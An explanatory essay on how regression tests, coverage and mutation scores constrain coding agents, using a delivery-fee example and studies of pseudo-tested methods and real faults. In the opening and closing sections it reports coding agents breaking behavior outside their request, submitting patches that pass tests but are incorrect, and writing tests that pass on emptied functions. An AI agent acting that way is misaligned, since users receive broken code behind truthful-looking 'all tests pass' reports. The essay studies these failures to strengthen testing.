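# Regression test suites as specifications of preserved behavior for coding agents

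## What a test suite requires of a changed program

A regression test suite is a stored set of tests that a program passes now and should still pass after every change. A regression is behavior that worked until a change broke it. Programmers wrote these suites to guard against their own and their colleagues' mistakes. The suites now also guard against mistakes by coding agents, which are AI systems that read a code repository, edit it, run commands and revise their work based on the results.

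People typically ask a coding agent for one change, such as a bug fix or a new option. They hardly ever list what should stay the same, because a sizable program does thousands of things that nobody would think to mention. In many projects, only the test suite records those things in a form a computer can check. Bender's *Testing Overview*, a chapter on how Google tests its software, tells engineers to "test everything that you don't want to break". If an unrelated team's change passes all of a product's tests and still breaks the product, the product's own team has to fix it and add the missing tests.

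Agents break things they were not asked to touch. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten agents on 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, built from the histories of 140 Python projects. After each request, they ran tests hidden from the agent and counted a regression whenever a test that had passed before the agent's submission failed after it. The share of chains with at least one regression ranged from 22.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 42.8% for Kimi K3. Usually the failing test checked something the same agent had built for an earlier request. When an AI judge labeled the failed requests, damage to behavior outside the request was the most common cause of failure for all but one model.

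*TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark built around a numerical computing framework, counts the patches that break at least one of the project's existing tests. The newest Claude agent broke existing tests in 16.1% of its patches, and Codex 5.4 in 36.7%. Codex 5.4 solved more tasks than its predecessor but also broke existing tests more often, so agents that get better at making requested changes don't necessarily get better at preserving existing behavior.

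These figures count only the regressions that a test detected. A change can also break behavior that no test checks while every test passes. How much behavior goes unchecked depends on the suite.

### Tests, assertions and coverage

A test calls a piece of the program with a known input and compares the result with an expected one. The statement that makes the comparison is the assertion. Take a shop that charges 5 for delivery unless the order comes to at least 50 or the customer is a member:

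```python
def fee(total, member):
    if total >= 50 or member:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Suppose its whole test suite consists of two assertions:

```python
assert fee(60, False) == 0
assert fee(20, False) == 5
```

Coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests execute. Line coverage counts lines, so if the tests execute 90 of a program's 100 lines, it is 90%. Branch coverage counts the ways execution can go at each decision, so an `if` contributes two branches, one for a true condition and one for a false one. The first test of `fee` takes the true branch and runs `return 0`, and the second takes the false branch and runs `return 5`. Line and branch coverage are both 100%, even though no test calls `fee` with a member.

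Coverage also doesn't depend on the assertions. Bender points out that it only measures "that a line was invoked, not what happened as a result". Both calls to `fee` would still produce the same 100% coverage if their assertions were deleted.

Benchmarks for coding agents sort tests by how the requested change should affect their results. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects, each with a reference patch, the change the project's developers had made to solve it. Each problem has at least one fail-to-pass test, which fails before the change and must pass after it because it checks what the request asked for. A pass-to-pass test passes before the change and must still pass afterwards, so it is a regression test. A median of 51 further tests per problem check that earlier functionality still works. A patch succeeds only if every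 test of both kinds passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that a patch that fixes the bug but breaks something else therefore scores the same as failing to produce a valid patch.

A request can also reduce the number of tests that protect existing behavior. If the shop wants to raise its charge from 5 to 8, the second test of `fee` has to change to expect 8, which makes it a fail-to-pass test. Only `fee(60, False) == 0` then still protects the old behavior.

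### The programs a suite admits

Write T for the suite that applies after a change, and A(T) for the set of all programs on which every test in T passes. These are the programs the suite admits. Write f for the old program and D for the inputs on which the user wants nothing to change, which leaves out whatever the request itself concerns. Let p(x) stand for everything an outside observer could see program p do on input x. The user wants a program from a smaller set:

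K = { p in A(T) : p(x) = f(x) for every x in D }

An agent can stop at any program in A(T) and truthfully report that all tests pass. If that program is outside K, it departs from the old behavior on some input that matters, and the tests do not detect the change.

Research on automated program repair, the older field in which programs search for bug fixes, has described test suites in much the same way. *Program Repair* (2022) calls the test suite an incomplete specification and separates the patches that pass the given tests (P) from the correct ones among them (C). The remaining patches, P − C, pass the tests but are incorrect. Any patch in P is called "plausible". In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) insist on distinguishing "plausible" from "correct", since a patch that is plausible under one suite may fail a broader one.

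K usually contains many programs, since the same behavior can be implemented in many ways. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, 45 of which were worded differently from the developers' own patches.

Suppose `fee` takes totals that are whole numbers from 0 to 99 and always returns either 0 or 5. There are then 200 possible inputs and 2^200 possible behaviors. The two tests fix the output for two inputs, so 2^198 behaviors pass, and only one of them matches the original on every input. Each test on a new input halves the number that pass, so 100 tests on different inputs would still leave 2^100.

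That count overstates the danger, because almost all of those behaviors are ones nobody would write, with fees that jump about at random from one total to the next. What matters is whether A(T) contains changes that an agent might plausibly make, and here it does. Suppose the user asks for a tidier function and the agent returns this:

```python
def fee(total, member):
    return 0 if total >= 50 else 5
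```

Both tests still pass and coverage is still 100%, but every member with a small order now pays 5 for delivery.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) gives some idea of how often agent patches that pass the tests on real projects fall outside K. It took agent patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench problems that people had checked. An adversarial auditor then tried to write new tests that the agent's patch failed and the reference patch passed, and it succeeded for 26.8% of the patches. This figure could overstate the share of programs outside K, because some of those patches may be acceptable. Wu and colleagues warn that a reference patch contains incidental choices, and that a different result on some input needs a separate judgment about what the requirement was. The figure could also be too low, since the auditor finds only the differences it tests for.

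The difference arises because tests are examples. Each one specifies the program's behavior for a particular input and leaves its behavior on untested inputs open, but a proof can cover every input up to a bound. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents formal proofs for 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), these proofs rule out crashes at chosen entry points for inputs under 64 MB in a modeled computing environment.

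A suite can also be too strict and reject programs that the user would gladly accept. An example is a test that requires the exact wording of an error message when nobody depends on that wording. Bender calls tests that over-specify the expected outcome brittle, and notes that they can fail after unrelated changes and discourage people from improving the code. More assertions aren't always better, because a suite that checked every incidental detail of the current program would leave an agent no room to do what the user asked.

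### Mutants and the mutation score

Nobody can list A(T) for a real program. Mutation testing samples it instead. A tool makes copies of the program, each with one small deliberate alteration, and runs the suite on every copy. Each copy is a mutant. If at least one test fails on a mutant, the suite has killed it. If all the tests pass, the mutant survives. The mutation score is the share killed, and *Sentinel* (2021) defines it with a correction for equivalent mutants, those that behave exactly like the original:

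mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Here are six mutants of `fee`, none of which is equivalent to the original function. The middle column shows results for the first two tests, and the last column shows results after adding `fee(50, False) == 0` and `fee(20, True) == 0`.

| Alteration | Two tests | Four tests |
|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `>` | survives | killed |
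| `50` becomes `55` | survives | killed |
| `or member` removed | survives | killed |
| `>=` becomes `<` | killed | killed |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | killed | killed |
| `return 5` becomes `return 0` | killed | killed |
| Mutation score | 3/6 | 6/6 |

The two tests have a mutation score of 50%, although their coverage is 100%. The surviving mutants are more useful than the score because each is a specific edit that the suite would not detect. The third surviving mutant is the agent's tidier function.

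The number of tests matters less than which behavior they check. Adding `fee(70, False) == 0`, `fee(80, False) == 0` and `fee(10, False) == 5` to the original two tests more than doubles the suite, but the score stays at 3/6. *MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for suites of 20 tests that a language model wrote for each of a set of short programming problems. The best quarter of the tests, typically the first five, accounted for over 85% of the mutation score that all 20 achieved. About 60% of the later assertions tested logic whose mutants earlier tests had already killed.

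The two tests in the last column do better because each checks a case the old tests didn't. The test with an order of exactly 50 kills the first two surviving mutants, since both would charge for it. The test with a member's order of 20 kills the third, bringing the score to 6/6.

The suite still does not fully determine the fee rule. If the threshold of 50 is replaced with a whole number t, the test `fee(50, False) == 0` requires t to be at most 50, and `fee(20, False) == 5` requires it to be more than 20. The other two tests do not narrow this range, so all thirty values from 21 to 50 pass, though only 50 is correct. An agent that changed 50 to 25 would give free delivery to every non-member who spends between 25 and 49, and the suite would still have all tests passing, full coverage and a perfect mutation score.

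The score did not reflect this because none of the six mutants lowers the threshold. Adding the 29 wrong thresholds from 21 to 49 as mutants, with the suite unchanged, drops the score from 6/6 to 6/35, or 17%. One more test, `fee(49, False) == 5`, kills all 29 and raises the score to 35/35.

The choice of mutants can also inflate a suite's score. The two original tests scored 3/6. Adding three mutants in which `return 0` becomes `return 2`, `return 3` or `return 4` raises the score to 6/9, because the first test kills all three, as it killed `return 1`. Yet the suite detects nothing it didn't detect before. *Search-Based Generation of Undetected Quantum Circuit Mutants* (2026) describes this kind of inflation and states that the score depends on the mutants and their quality as well as on the suite. A mutation score is therefore hard to interpret without an account of the mutants, and scores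 from two different tools are even harder to compare.

Most tools produce mutants from a fixed list of rules. Zhu and colleagues' tool has six kinds of rules, which alter arithmetic operators, comparisons, logical operators, assignments, constants and signs. It can turn `or` into `and`, a mutant that `fee(60, False)` kills. It has no rule for deleting one side of an `or`, so it would never produce the mutant that matches the agent's simplification.

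Language models can write mutants that no such rule would produce. In an example from *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a model changed a call that counts a dataset's rows into one that counts its columns. A person might make the same mistake, and a test on a table with equal numbers of rows and columns would not catch it.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (2024) sets out two assumptions behind the case for small alterations. The first is that programmers write nearly correct programs, so real faults are small deviations. The second is that tests which reveal simple errors also tend to reveal complex ones. Because both assumptions are about faults in practice, it takes evidence to establish how well scores predict the detection of real faults. An agent that rewrites a whole function may fit the first assumption less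 well, since its version may differ greatly from the old one.

### Equivalent mutants

Suppose a mutation tool changes `total >= 50` to `total > 49`. If totals are always whole numbers, the two conditions agree on every order, so the mutant is equivalent to the original and no test can kill it. If the shop prices in fractions, an order of 49.50 satisfies only the second condition, so a test can kill the mutant. Equivalence can therefore depend on which inputs are possible, and that information may not appear anywhere in the code.

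If D is the set of all possible inputs, a killed mutant lies outside A(T). An equivalent mutant lies inside K and is a harmless rewrite that an agent should be free to make. A mutant that survives without being equivalent lies inside A(T) but outside K, and only this kind shows a weakness in the suite. Both kinds of survivor produce the same test results, so someone has to work out which is which.

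No general method can recognize every equivalent mutant, because program equivalence is undecidable, as *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) notes. Suppose a function runs an arbitrary program Q, which needs no input, and then returns 0, while a mutant of the function returns 1 instead. If Q stops, the two versions return different values. If Q runs forever, neither version returns anything, so they are equivalent. A method that recognized every equivalent mutant could therefore determine whether any such Q stops, which would solve the halting problem, and no algorithm can do that.

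Equivalence can still be easy to check in individual cases. `fee` has 200 possible inputs, so a loop could quickly compare a mutant with the original on all of them. Tools can filter out some equivalent mutants in larger programs, but never all.

Researchers differ on how much unrecognized equivalent mutants matter. *Search-Based Generation of Undetected Quantum Circuit Mutants* treats them as a significant problem that makes suites look worse than they are and takes developers a lot of time. Wang and colleagues consider their share typically negligible and leave them in the denominator. According to *Sentinel*, people usually compute the score this way, as if every mutant could be killed. Published scores are therefore often slightly lower than the defined score, which excludes equivalent mutants. If `total > 49` joined the six mutants and nobody recognized it as equivalent, the four-test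 suite would score 6/7, and no additional test could raise that score.

### Three gaps

Behavior can escape a suite in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest gap in a test suite is code that no test runs. Suppose `fee` also had a line that charged 15 for overseas orders, and no test included one. An agent could change the 15 to any other number, or delete the line, without failing a test. A coverage report reliably shows such untested lines, so an agent or a reviewer can check for them before the change.

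Tests can also run code without any assertion checking what it does. If we keep the two original calls to `fee` but delete the comparisons, coverage remains 100%, but the mutation score falls from 3/6 to 0/6 because none of the six mutants crashes the program. The extreme case is a pseudo-tested method, which tests run but whose whole body a developer can remove without any test failing.

*Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) describes a milder real case in a charting program. The tests checked only that drawing a chart raised no exception, so a patch that prevented the exception by skipping the drawing passed them. The suite needed an assertion about the picture to catch this, and new inputs would not have helped.

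The last gap is code that tests run and check, but on too few inputs or conditions. The member rule and the threshold are both examples. In the second test, `fee(20, False)`, Python evaluates `member` and an assertion checks the result, but `member` is False, as it is in the first test. The same 2017 paper describes a real case in which a variable called `repeat` was true in every test that had passed before the patch and false in every test that had failed. A wrong patch produced correct outputs on all of these tests, so stricter assertions would not have caught it.

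This gap is the hardest to see from the test results because coverage is complete and the assertions are sound. Mutants expose it only if someone creates the right ones, as the 29 missing thresholds showed. Closing it requires testing an input that nobody has tried, and choosing that input requires knowing which distinctions users care about, such as whether a customer should pay for delivery on an order of 49.

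## Pseudo-tested methods: code that tests run but do not check

A method is pseudo-tested if tests run it but none would fail if its body were deleted. Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner coined the term in 2016 and found such methods in every Java project they studied. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues repeated the work on 21 open-source Java projects with a different tool, then asked developers which of the gaps in testing were worth closing (*A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, 2018).

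### Emptying methods one at a time

Their tool, Descartes, extends PIT, a mutation testing tool for Java. Instead of altering one small detail, Descartes removes a method's entire body, a technique known as extreme mutation. It works like this:

1. Run the suite and list every method that at least one test executes.
2. Drop methods that developers rarely test directly, such as simple getters and setters, deprecated methods, and methods that are already empty or only return a constant.
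3. Empty the body of each remaining method. If the method has to return something, make versions that return fixed values instead: true and false for a boolean, 0 and 1 for an integer, an empty string and "A" for a string, null for most objects.
4. Put each version into an otherwise unchanged copy of the program and run the tests that cover it.
5. If no test fails on any version, flag the method as pseudo-tested. If a test fails on at least one version, the method counts as "required".

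The delivery function `fee` returns an integer, so Descartes' rules would replace its body with `return 0` and then with `return 1`. At least one of the two original tests fails on each version, because one expects 0 and the other expects 5. If the tests called `fee` without comparing its result, both versions would pass and `fee` would be pseudo-tested. Trying two values guards against a constant that happens to match the expected result. If the suite contained only `fee(60, False) == 0`, `return 0` would pass but `return 1` would fail.

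A method can be required even when the tests check little of what it does. `fee` is required under the original two tests, although they don't check free delivery for members. A method can even be required when no test asserts anything about its result, if returning null makes the program crash during a test.

### How common they are

Vera-Pérez and colleagues analyzed 28,808 methods and found that 2,540 of them, or 9%, were pseudo-tested. The share ranged from 1% to 46% across projects, with a median of about 4%. Two large projects, the charting library JFreeChart and the PDF library PDFBox, account for more than a third of the pseudo-tested methods. Niedermayr's team had reported a higher range, from 6% to 53%. Vera-Pérez and colleagues attribute the difference to their exclusion of deprecated methods and their use of additional return values.

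The 46% comes from SCIFIO, a library that reads and writes scientific image formats. Of its 72 pseudo-tested methods, 62 belong to a single class that inserts metadata into medical images. The tests run that class but do not check for the metadata. The problem with PDFBox, at 21%, is that people can check some of its output only by looking at it.

Projects whose tests covered a larger share of their methods tended to have fewer pseudo-tested methods, with a correlation of -0.67. But coverage does not reliably predict how many methods are pseudo-tested in a single project. The tests of AuthZForce and XWiki Rendering cover similar shares of their methods, 47% and 45%, but 4% of the analyzed methods are pseudo-tested in AuthZForce and 12% in XWiki Rendering. Vera-Pérez and colleagues think the correlation arises because well-tested projects generally have both higher coverage and better checks.

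Results for commercial code are similar. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (Betka and Wagner, 2021) examined a large Java project from the semiconductor industry, at a company with an 80% line-coverage policy, and found that 291 of 2,041 methods (14%) were pseudo-tested. Counting the lines of those methods as uncovered would lower the project's line coverage from 89% to 82%. The project's 11,424 unit tests normally finish in 12 seconds. Extreme mutation took 13 minutes, compared with 37 minutes for PIT's default mutants and four hours for its full set.

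*Exploring Pseudo-Testedness* (Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn, 2024), a later replication, studied 27 Java projects, 23 of them chosen at random from a public repository. About 8% of the covered methods were pseudo-tested, but seven projects had none. None of the seven had more than 24 covered methods, so their small size may explain the result better than the quality of their tests. The 8% figure also uses a broader definition, which includes methods where only one of the fixed values went undetected.

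All of these counts come from Java, while SWE-bench consists of Python projects. *PyPseudo* (Bekele, 2025) adapted the technique to Python, and the Rust tool cargo-mutants was inspired by Descartes. In an example from the cargo-mutants documentation, a test reached a function that copies symbolic links, but no test failed when the tool replaced the function's body with a default result that reports success. These tools can measure a Python or Rust project directly, which is safer than assuming that the Java figure of 9% applies.

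### Why the tests still pass

Apache Commons IO, a Java library for input and output, has a class called `TeeOutputStream` that sends whatever a program writes to two destinations. Rewritten in Python, its test looked roughly like this:

```python
def test_tee():
    left, right = Buffer(), Buffer()
    tee = TeeOutputStream(left, right)
    tee.write(data)
    assert left.contents() == right.contents()
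```

With the body of `write` removed, both buffers stay empty, so they are equal and the test passes. The assertion checks that the two copies agree but not that they contain the data. Vera-Pérez and colleagues changed the test to write the same data directly to a third buffer and compare each copy with it, and the project accepted the change.

In another Apache library, Commons Codec, the only test of `isEncodeEqual` had no assertion. It called the method on each name pair in a list and stored the result in a variable, so it would have passed even if the method always returned true or always returned false. The method was supposed to return true for every pair, but when the researchers added an assertion to check this, the test failed on the first pair, Meyer and Müller. The test data was wrong, and nobody had noticed because the test never checked the results.

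These are two of eight testing problems that the team picked by hand from seven projects. Three were weak assertions, as in the `TeeOutputStream` test, two were missing assertions, two were misplaced assertions and one was a missing input. In one of the misplaced cases, a test in Amazon's Java toolkit put the assertion inside a stand-in for a network socket, in a function that `prepareSocket` was supposed to call. Once `prepareSocket` was empty, nothing called that function, so the assertion never ran and the test passed. The fix was to move the assertion after the call.

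Many tests can run a method without checking its effect. In Sat4j, a solver for logic problems, 68 tests ran the method `learn`, which contains important optimizations. All 68 passed without it because the solver reached the same answers either way. The lead developer added a harder problem to the tests, one on which the optimization makes a difference. An agent that removed `learn` before then would have slowed the solver without failing a test.

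Betka and Wagner examined 25 of the pseudo-tested methods in the semiconductor project. Eight had tests with no assertions, and three had good tests that left something out, such as the header of a table whose rows they checked. The tests ran the other 14 only incidentally, for instance to write a log. Adding some of the missing checks required changing the program itself. For example, tests opened and closed network connections without verifying that either step had worked, and the researchers had to add a way to count open sessions before they could verify it.

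### Smaller gaps in methods that pass the check

Removing a method's whole body is a coarse check. *Descartes* (2018), the paper that presented the tool, acknowledges that required methods can have testing problems too. To measure how much the tool misses, Maton's team deleted individual statements or replaced them with a default value. They found 722 statements that the tests ran but that could be changed in this way without a test failing. Of these, 350 (48%) were in required methods.

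*Where Tests Fall Short* (Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn, 2026) gives the example of a method that builds an XML tag from a name and some content. Its test asserts only that the result contains the closing tag. Emptying the method makes the test fail, so the method is required. Deleting only the line that adds the content leaves the test passing, so a change could lose all the text between the tags. On the study's 30 Java classes, finding such statements took a median of about 20 seconds per class, quick enough for an agent to do before editing a class.

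Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026), in *Covered Is Not Checked*, took 32,944 branch outcomes that the tests of 11 Java projects covered and forced each decision to go the other way. For 18.2% of the outcomes, execution took a different path but no test failed. Even among methods with every branch outcome covered, a third had at least one such outcome. In Commons CLI, a library for reading command-line options, the tests covered all eight outcomes in a method that describes an option as text. Seven of them could be reversed without any test failing, because the tests only checked that the text existed and began with a certain prefix.

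Ordinary mutation scores mostly agree with the extreme check. In all 21 projects of the 2018 study, tests killed a smaller share of ordinary mutants in pseudo-tested methods than in required ones. In PDFBox, they killed 32% in pseudo-tested methods and 68% in required ones, and in SCIFIO, 1% and 84%. Maton's team found scores of 40% and 82% across their 27 projects.

Vera-Pérez and colleagues found 63 pseudo-tested methods in which tests killed every ordinary mutant. In one of these methods, from jsoup, a library for reading web pages, all 69 mutants that PIT made crashed the program and so failed a test, but deleting the whole body caused no crash and no failure. Rahman and colleagues report that 26.3% of the mutants killed in their study failed tests only through an unexpected exception. A test suite with a high mutation score may therefore detect changes that crash the program but miss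 an agent's clean deletion of a method body.

### Which gaps matter

The lead developers of three projects went through 101 pseudo-tested methods with the researchers on video calls. They thought 30 were worth more testing: 6 of 13 in AuthZForce, 8 of 35 in Sat4j and 16 of 53 in Spoon, a tool for analyzing Java code. They wanted tests for core functions, widely used methods and methods that outside programs depend on. They saw little point in testing generated code, debugging messages, rarely used features, or short methods that seemed too simple to get wrong.

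So a suite can have many of these gaps and still protect most of what its developers care about. Rahman and colleagues found something similar when they examined 22 of their undetected changes. Eleven needed a new input to reveal a difference, and two had visible effects that no assertion checked. Eight did not affect the relevant result, such as a change to a shortcut that only saves a comparison. The last was an artifact of the measurement.

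The developers were asked whether each method justified the time to write or repair a test, so their answers don't show that the other 71 methods can be deleted. Spoon's developers, for example, declined to test methods that only pass a call on to another method. If someone emptied one of those, its callers would no longer reach the other method. Leaving it untested is reasonable while the people who edit the code know what it is for and have no reason to change it. Some of the 71 probably do nothing that anyone needs, but others are untested because nobody expected to lose them.

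### When an agent decides what is dispensable

An agent asked to simplify a module or remove dead code has to decide whether behavior can be removed. For a pseudo-tested method, running the test suite cannot help with that decision. According to LWN's article on the Rust tool, the tool finds code that is "buggy, unnecessary, underspecified, or just hard to test". Only the unnecessary code is safe to delete, but the tests still pass when any of the four kinds is removed.

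An agent can work out some of the developers' reasons from the repository by recognizing generated files and logging and by searching for callers. But it may have no way to know that a customer's program calls a method, or that the team is moving a feature to another interface. Vera-Pérez and colleagues found that when a method met the criteria on both sides, developers decided from their own knowledge of the project, and concluded that the decision would be difficult to automate. In a follow-up in the semiconductor industry, *Towards practical application of mutation testing in industry* (2022), Betka and Wagner inspected more than 1,000 mutants and held a focus group with five developers. They concluded that developers' motives for dealing with a mutant are mostly unrelated to the code, which supports the earlier finding. Today's agents can read documentation and issue histories, so they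 may recover more of this knowledge than the tools of 2018 could, provided that somebody wrote it down.

Tests can also miss many faults in the code that agents edit. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) made ordinary mutants of code that agents had patched in 271 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The original versions of the test files the agents had edited killed 45.6% of the mutants, though other test files in the same projects might have killed more. The benchmark's own tests, which include those the developers wrote for the fix, killed 77.1%. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that agents also write tests that pass on an emptied function, so having the agent add tests first does not guarantee better protection.

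In AuthZForce, the method `checkNumberOfArgs` throws an exception if a caller supplies fewer than two inputs. Six tests run it, all with enough inputs, so the exception never occurs and the method is pseudo-tested. An agent tidying the code could think the check is redundant because no test triggers it, and the whole suite would still pass if the agent removed it. AuthZForce's developers considered checks like this one important enough to specify as accurately as possible, because they keep invalid input from reaching later operations.

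## Whether mutation scores predict the detection of real faults

A high mutation score is useful to someone running a coding agent only if suites that kill more mutants also catch more of the mistakes that people and agents actually make. Researchers have disagreed about whether they do since the 1990s. Mutants are small alterations, so the case for the score assumes that real errors are also small, and that tests which catch simple errors also catch complex ones. Researchers call the second assumption the coupling effect. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) defines a complex fault as coupled to a group of simple ones if any test that catches the whole group also catches the complex fault.

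The delivery function `fee` can illustrate both outcomes. With the test for an order of 49, its suite has five tests and kills all 35 mutants. Suppose an agent deletes the `if` statement, so that everyone pays 5. The test `fee(60, False) == 0` fails, as the coupling effect predicts. Now suppose the agent decides that free delivery for members was only meant for orders of 20 or more:

```python
def fee(total, member):
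    if total >= 50 or (member and total >= 20):
        return 0
    return 5
```

All five tests pass even though members with orders under 20 now pay for delivery. This fault isn't coupled to any of the 35 mutants. Only studies of real faults can show how often real faults are like this.

### Real faults in five Java programs

Just and colleagues collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they prepared two versions of the program that differed only in the fix. They built pairs of test suites from the developers' tests, with the suites in each pair identical except for one new or modified test that exposed the fault. If mutants are a fair substitute for faults, the suite with that test should also kill mutants that the other suite missed.

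The mutation score rose in 362 of the 480 pairs (75%), while statement coverage rose in 222 (46%). The fault-exposing test killed an average of 28 additional mutants when it increased coverage, many of them presumably just because it ran new code. When coverage stayed the same, it killed an average of two additional mutants, and in 40% of those pairs it killed none. The team had generated about 230,000 mutants, several hundred per fault, so very few of them were closely related to any particular fault.

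In all, 73% of the faults were coupled to at least one mutant. The team read the other 95 and judged that better rules for making mutants would have helped with 32. They saw no suitable rule for the remaining 63, or 17% of all faults. In 37 of these, the developers had got an algorithm wrong and had to modify or rewrite it. In another seven, they had to delete extra code, such as an unneeded special case. The reinterpreted `fee` has a fault of this kind, since deleting `and total >= 20` repairs it.

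The team also generated 35,141 suites with automatic tools, to see whether suites that caught a fault had higher mutation scores than suites that missed it. They counted only mutants in code that both suites in a comparison ran, so that differences in coverage couldn't account for the result. For 182 of 194 faults, the suites that caught the fault scored significantly higher. In four of the five programs, fault detection also correlated more strongly with mutation score than with statement coverage.

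Earlier evidence was much more limited. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) concluded that generated mutants resemble real faults, but the only real faults they studied were 38 bugs in one C program of about 5,000 lines. When Namin and Kakarla repeated the study on the same program with a different mutation tool, they found only a weak correlation.

### The effect of suite size

A large suite tends to kill more mutants and catch more bugs than a small one because it has more tests. This can make the mutation score look informative when it isn't. In a pool of 100 tests, for example, 99 might each kill a different mutant, while the last kills none but is the only one that exposes a certain bug. A random suite of 10 tests would kill about 10% of the mutants and have a 10% chance of catching the bug. A random suite of 90 tests would kill about 90% and have a 90% chance. Across suites of all sizes,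 a higher score therefore goes with a better chance of catching the bug. But among suites of 10 tests, those that catch the bug kill nine mutants, one fewer than those that miss it.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, showed how much suite size can affect the correlation between coverage and effectiveness. They drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' tests of five Java programs, with 1,000 suites at each size from three tests upward, and compared each suite's coverage with the mutants it killed. For Joda Time, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.85 when they ignored size and roughly zero among suites of the same size. For Apache POI, the correlation on one version of the measure fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and coverage type. They describe correlations under 0.4 as low and those from 0.4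 to 0.7 as moderate. They advised using coverage to find under-tested code but not as a quality target. But they measured effectiveness in mutants, so they assumed the link to real faults that Just's team was testing.

In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018), Papadakis, Shin and colleagues sampled test suites for nine C and Java programs with known real faults, using both developer-written and generated tests. When they controlled for suite size, every correlation between mutation score and real-fault detection was weak. They criticized Just's team for not controlling for size.

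The criticism applies to the generated suites in the 2014 study, which varied widely in size. One tool's suites averaged 68 tests and another's about 6,900. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the largest suites, averaging almost 48,000 tests, detected only two faults. They came from a tool that only tries to make programs crash. The criticism applies less to the 73% figure, since the suites behind it differed by a single test. A different weakness of that figure is that almost any new test might kill another mutant or two, and the study had no comparison group of new tests that exposed no fault.

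Papadakis and colleagues also found that the suites with the highest mutation scores caught significantly more faults than random suites of the same size. This is compatible with a weak correlation because fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults. A moderate difference in score can therefore come entirely from mutants unrelated to a given fault, but a suite that kills nearly every mutant will probably kill the few relevant ones too. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) proposed probabilistic coupling, a method for assessing how well a set of test goals, such as mutants, represents a given fault.

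### Suites written by language models

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, repeated the work of Inozemtseva and Holmes and of Papadakis's team on tests written by language models. They took 318 Java methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs with the buggy and fixed versions of each program. Eleven models, two of which ran both with and without extended reasoning, wrote tests for both versions of every method, producing 8,268 suites with 101,123 tests in total. A suite counted as catching a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one.

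The suites that the models wrote from the fixed code are the most relevant to regression testing, because they resemble tests written for a working program before an agent changes it. The team repeatedly drew groups of 100 methods with their suites, then correlated each group's average mutation score with the share of bugs caught. They also compared the 13 model settings, treating each as a single data point. The table gives the correlations with real-bug detection, using the share of all mutants killed as the mutation score.

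| Suites compared | Mutation score | Branch coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All models pooled | 0.475 | 0.385 |
| Within one model | below 0.4 | mostly below 0.2 |
| Across the 13 model settings | 0.863 | 0.861 |

When the team counted only mutants in code that the tests ran, the pooled correlation was slightly higher, at 0.511, which still leaves about three quarters of the variation in bug detection unexplained. The correlation across models is strong, but it is based on 13 data points and may mostly reflect that better models write better tests in every respect. Branch coverage, which takes much less computation to measure, ranked the models about equally well.

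A maintainer with one agent and one repository can't use differences between models, so the weak correlation within a model is more relevant to them. However, each model wrote one suite per version of a method, so this correlation mainly compares suites for different methods. Papadakis's team came closer to the maintainer's question by comparing many suites for the same program.

Zhao and colleagues disagree with the older studies about the effect of suite size. The number of tests in a suite had almost no correlation with its mutation score (0.031 in the pooled data) and only a weak one with bug detection. When they cut every suite to 3, 5 or 10 tests, the correlation between mutation score and bug detection across models stayed between 0.70 and 0.83, although the pooled correlation was weak. They attribute the difference to how the suites were built. A model writes tests for one method,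 and writes more if the method needs more, whereas the older studies drew tests from a whole project's pool, where each extra test tends to reach something new. A project's regression suite is closer to that pool, so I still expect size to matter there.

The results change when the code under test is already buggy. `StringUtils.equals` in Defects4J should return true when it compares "abc" with the same text stored in a different type of object, but the buggy version returned false. A model wrote a test that expected true when given the fixed code and false when given the buggy code. For suites written from buggy code, coverage correlated only weakly with bug detection in every comparison. The mutation score doesn't apply to bug-exposing tests, because mutation testing starts from a suite that passes, which excludes them. A suite can therefore score well by asserting the current behavior,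 bugs included, and would then reject an agent's correct repair.

The study covers only Java, one way of prompting, and models from 2025 or earlier.

### Why agents' errors may differ from mutants

The assumption that errors are small fits a programmer who edits a few lines of nearly correct code, but a coding agent may rewrite a whole function, drop a branch that looks redundant, reinterpret a feature or change dozens of files at once. Wrong algorithms were the largest group of faults that Just's team could not couple to any mutant, and an agent that rewrites code has many chances to introduce one.

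The same study includes another kind of fault, from the charting library JFreeChart. A helper method checked that data was present before using it, but one piece of code read the data directly, without the check. Other tests already killed every mutant of the helper, so a test that exposed the fault killed no additional mutants. An agent editing many files would make the same mistake if it moved a check into a helper but overlooked one of the callers.

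Dropped branches are closer to what mutation tools can imitate, since many tools delete statements. But Just and colleagues found 12 faults that the tools missed because the tools usually don't delete statements that direct the flow of execution, such as `return`. A suite that catches all the small changes can also miss larger deletions. All 69 mutants of the jsoup method crashed, but the suite didn't detect the removal of the method's whole body.

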